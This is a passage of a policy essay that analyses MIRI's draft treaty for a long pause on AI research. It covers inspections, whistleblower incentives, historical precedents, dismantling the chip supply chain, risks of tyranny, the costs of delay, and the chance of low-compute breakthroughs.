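AI systems are a bigger problem for the ban now than when MIRI published the draft. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI research much, so the draft concentrates on training and doesn't restrict most inference. AI already does a growing part of the research at companies such as Anthropic, and Scher expects it to do a substantial share, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. If so, a covert project would need chips but few or no experts.

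Inspectors would have to check what people ask AI models to do as well as what companies train. Scher suggests software that screens requests and answers for banned research, although users could disguise their work. Governments could also allow only approved models, or limit computer code to 5% of the training data so that new models would be poor at AI research. Screening software has to cover nearly every relevant chip to be useful, which makes it far more intrusive than counting large training runs. But people may object less to close monitoring of AI systems than of scientists.

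### How inspectors could check

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance or make cheating harder. But many discoveries need only a few chips, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. Inspectors would therefore have to focus on the people who do the research and on the large clusters where a discovery becomes useful.

Small experiments can mislead, so a group that found a promising method on a few hidden chips would want to test it on a big cluster. Most big clusters would be under supervision, and software could compare the training code there with methods known before the agreement and flag anything that looked new for a human to review. This wouldn't catch a project with its own secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

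Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find a secret project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A long pause gives insiders more time to come forward. If 150 people worked on a secret project and each had a 0.1% chance of reporting it in any year, inspectors would have a 14% chance of hearing about it within a year and a 78% chance within ten. A government that chose loyal staff and watched them closely could make those chances much lower.

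Openly declared organisations are easier to check. Inspectors could work inside them full-time, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Several employees from different departments could also be required to sign regular statements that no banned work was under way. Signed statements won't stop a determined cheat, but they make it harder for staff to claim later that they didn't know about it.

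The draft also provides for inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours. But the council has to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such an inspection, though no country has ever requested one. Under an AI agreement with the veto, the two most important members would have to rely on their own spies to check each other's compliance.

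### Precedents and the cost to science

Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government dropped a case against a magazine that wanted to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb, so the Supreme Court never ruled. Building a bomb also requires rare material, so secrecy is not the only barrier.

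Cryptography is a closer comparison because encryption methods are easy to copy and useful to ordinary people. The American government classed cryptography as a defence article and used export rules to hold back its private development and use until 1996. So a government can slow the spread of mathematical ideas for years, though people who would have benefited from them lose out. In 1975, a conference of biologists at Asilomar in California led to voluntary limits on genetic engineering, including a ban on certain especially dangerous experiments. That ban was much narrower than a ban on improving general-purpose AI would be.

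Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. From 1994, an international centre funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so a similar programme would be affordable. Extending it to the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would be much harder.

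The history of the Transformer shows how hard it would be to separate permitted research from forbidden research. Its inventors tested it mainly on translation, which looks like the kind of specific use that the draft permits. A regulator who allowed the work would have let through one of the most important advances in general AI, but stopping it would have delayed better translation and, later, better predictions of protein shapes. Over a decade, regulators would make many such decisions, and nobody would know what most of the forbidden projects might have found.

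The ban could also hinder the safety research that a pause is supposed to make time for, because someone who learns how a model works may also learn how to improve it. The technical body could approve exceptions, even for training above the limit, but researchers would have to explain their ideas to officials first. Scher warns that governments could abuse these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

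### Countries outside the agreement

A country that refused to join would have trouble buying AI chips or the machines that make them, because members would normally refuse to sell them. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with sanctions and visa bans. The draft allows them, as a last resort, to sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacking member would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

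Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but the two countries most able to build superintelligence both do. A threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be harder to believe and far more dangerous to carry out.

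The draft also needs a better record than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it most resembles. Most people still consider that treaty a success, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues regard even one superintelligence as comparable in danger to a large nuclear war, so even one such failure would be unacceptable.

Members could leave after giving 12 months' notice. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the remaining members could use that year to make sure the departing country didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. A small country might accept this, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China handing over its chips before leaving.

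MIRI proposes introducing these measures in stages. The United States and China would start by tracking their own chips and promising not to attack critical infrastructure with AI. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps.

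### Dismantling the chip supply chain

The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* that governments should get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back stray chips, perhaps at well above their value. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little except AI, since phones and laptops haven't improved much recently. Governments might have to watch people with industry experience, but they wouldn't need mass surveillance. He warns that the plan becomes less effective each year as chips spread and public models improve.

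The main benefit of removing chips and the factories that make them would be more time to respond if a country broke the pause. Scher and colleagues think a country starting without either might need a decade or more to build what it needed, whereas a rival that still has its chips needs 12 months to catch up in Gan's main example. Scher and colleagues still prefer to keep the chips, because existing AI is useful and access to chips gives countries a reason to join. They are also optimistic that inspectors could monitor the chips well enough.

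In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson gives another reason to have fewer chips. He worries that if the deal collapsed, chips held back from AI research would be available for a sudden race. That race could be faster than any that would have happened without the deal. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the Plan A team accepts that a version of the plan that limits compute rather than algorithms might be easier to enforce.

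The team's main doubt about dismantling chips is that a covert project could keep some hidden. A covert project with 100,000 chips would have little influence in a world with hundreds of millions, and Rodriguez and Cox summarise the team's view that it couldn't keep pace with open projects. If everyone else had destroyed their chips, the same project would be far ahead. One of the plan's authors imagines that in 2040, talks on restarting AI are dragging on and a covert project has made its methods ten to a hundred times more efficient.

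That story is numerically plausible. If the chips lasted three to six years on average, 4,000 to 19,000 of them would still work after ten years. To match Astra in 100 days with those chips, the project would need methods about 15 to 70 times better than today's. But the chips would keep failing, and after another ten years fewer than 4,000 would be left. The same author thinks dismantling could turn out to be at least as good as Plan A.

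Scher and colleagues care about the absolute number of unmonitored chips, because they think any superintelligence would threaten everyone, including its makers. On that view, destroying the declared chips doesn't make the hidden ones more dangerous. The Plan A team also worries about one country gaining power over the others, which depends more on a project's lead over its rivals than on its size.

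Halting chip production would achieve nearly the same result more slowly and less destructively, because most existing chips would fail within ten years. But the factories would have to close or switch to other products; otherwise a country could quickly restart them.

### Whether a long pause would lead to tyranny

Some critics think governments could sustain a pause for decades only by creating a global police state. As chips and methods improve, people can build dangerous AI with cheaper equipment, so governments have to watch more and more people. Governments have never managed to stop countries from becoming tax havens, and the pressure to break the ban would be far greater, because any country that did so could become enormously rich. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described how such control might extend to compulsory neck tags that record everything the wearer says and does. The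 critics add that the habits of a police state could outlast the pause, as differences in political culture between eastern and western Germany outlasted the Berlin Wall.

The argument depends on the equipment needed to train dangerous AI continuing to get cheaper, a trend the research ban is meant to prevent. If research fell to a tenth of its present level, the compute needed would fall only about fourfold in thirty years, and governments would have little reason to inspect home computers. But for those thirty years they would have to restrict what scientists study and publish. They would have to choose between closely supervising thousands of researchers from the start and using lighter controls that might later have to cover everyone.

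Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the agreement, but argue that the present course is much worse. If a private company builds an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people might control it. An earlier comparison by Barnett and Scher gives this argument only limited support. They rated the risk of harmful, permanent political arrangements as high for an American race to superintelligence, but medium for both a worldwide halt and today's light regulation.

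Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares chip controls to the rules for addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies register, keep records and accept inspections, and hardly anyone calls this a dictatorship. It estimates that Plan A's rules would make chips one of the most heavily regulated American industries and raise prices by perhaps a few percent. This is a good defence of counting chips, but it doesn't cover a ban on research, since Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithms, which MIRI's draft would often forbid.

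A pause might also continue after the reasons for it have gone. In 2011 Germany announced a three-month moratorium on some of its nuclear power, and it eventually closed every plant. Nobody can prove that an advanced AI is safe, so a government that demanded proof might wait forever. Under MIRI's draft, members would review the agreement every three years, but either the United States or China could block any relaxation or tightening of the rules.

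### What a long delay would cost

Much of the harm from a long pause falls on people who would have lived longer or better with advanced AI. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would end disease and ageing immediately. A ten-year pause would then lead to the deaths of about 7.5% of the people alive today. If the risk of extinction without a pause were 20%, the pause would save lives overall only if it cut that risk below about 13.5%. If the risk were 5%, even a pause that removed it completely would lead to more deaths than it prevented. About a quarter of the people now alive would die during a thirty-year pause, so it could save lives overall only if the risk without a pause were above 25%.

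These numbers overstate the harm of delay, because no technology could end all deaths at once. They also exclude future generations. Bostrom once calculated that if every possible future life counts equally, a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. In his 2026 work on timing, he counts only people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high risk can be worth taking. He tends to favour fast progress towards superintelligence, followed by a short pause before people use it fully.

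The disagreement is therefore partly about ethics and partly about the size of the risk. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 50% could support a thirty-year pause for the sake of people alive today, if it would cut the risk to below a third. To support the same pause at a 5% chance, they would need to give weight to future generations. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the Plan A researchers think people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but can't prevent it. If so, an indefinite pause would only delay it for an unknown length of time.

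### A method that needs little compute

All compute limits assume that dangerous AI takes a great deal of computing to train. The human brain is a reason to doubt this. By one common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the rated speed of one H100. Over thirty years, that adds up to about 10^24 FLOP, the largest training run that MIRI's draft would allow. Evolution has already shaped the brains people are born with, so an AI might need more computing than that. But a method that learned as efficiently as a person could produce human-level AI without exceeding the limit.

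Such a method would have to be a far bigger advance than any so far. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress in one step. Matching Astra in a year with sixteen H100s would require a 5,000-fold improvement, which is more than four Transformer-sized advances in a row. A member of the Plan A team writes in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that sudden improvements that work with very little compute have been rare. He would worry more if a pause led people to put more effort into finding them.

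If governments banned only today's methods, ambitious researchers would have a reason to look for different ones. The draft therefore defines AI broadly and lets officials restrict other approaches, such as imitating the brain, that seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

The danger grows with the length of the pause. If the chance of such a discovery were 1% a year, it would be 10% over ten years, 26% over thirty and 39% over fifty. If restrictions cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, the figures would be about 1%, 3% and 5%. Nobody knows the true rate. Tests of the models that members were still allowed to train would reveal steady progress, but they might give no warning of a single discovery made on a few chips.

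Members would have to set up secure ways for scientists to report an accidental discovery. If the discoverer reported the method and it stayed secret, officials could lower the thresholds and decide what to do next. If the method was already public, the thresholds would soon have to be low enough to cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They concede that world leaders might then have to choose between trusting that no covert project would succeed and abandoning the agreement so that they could build superintelligence themselves.
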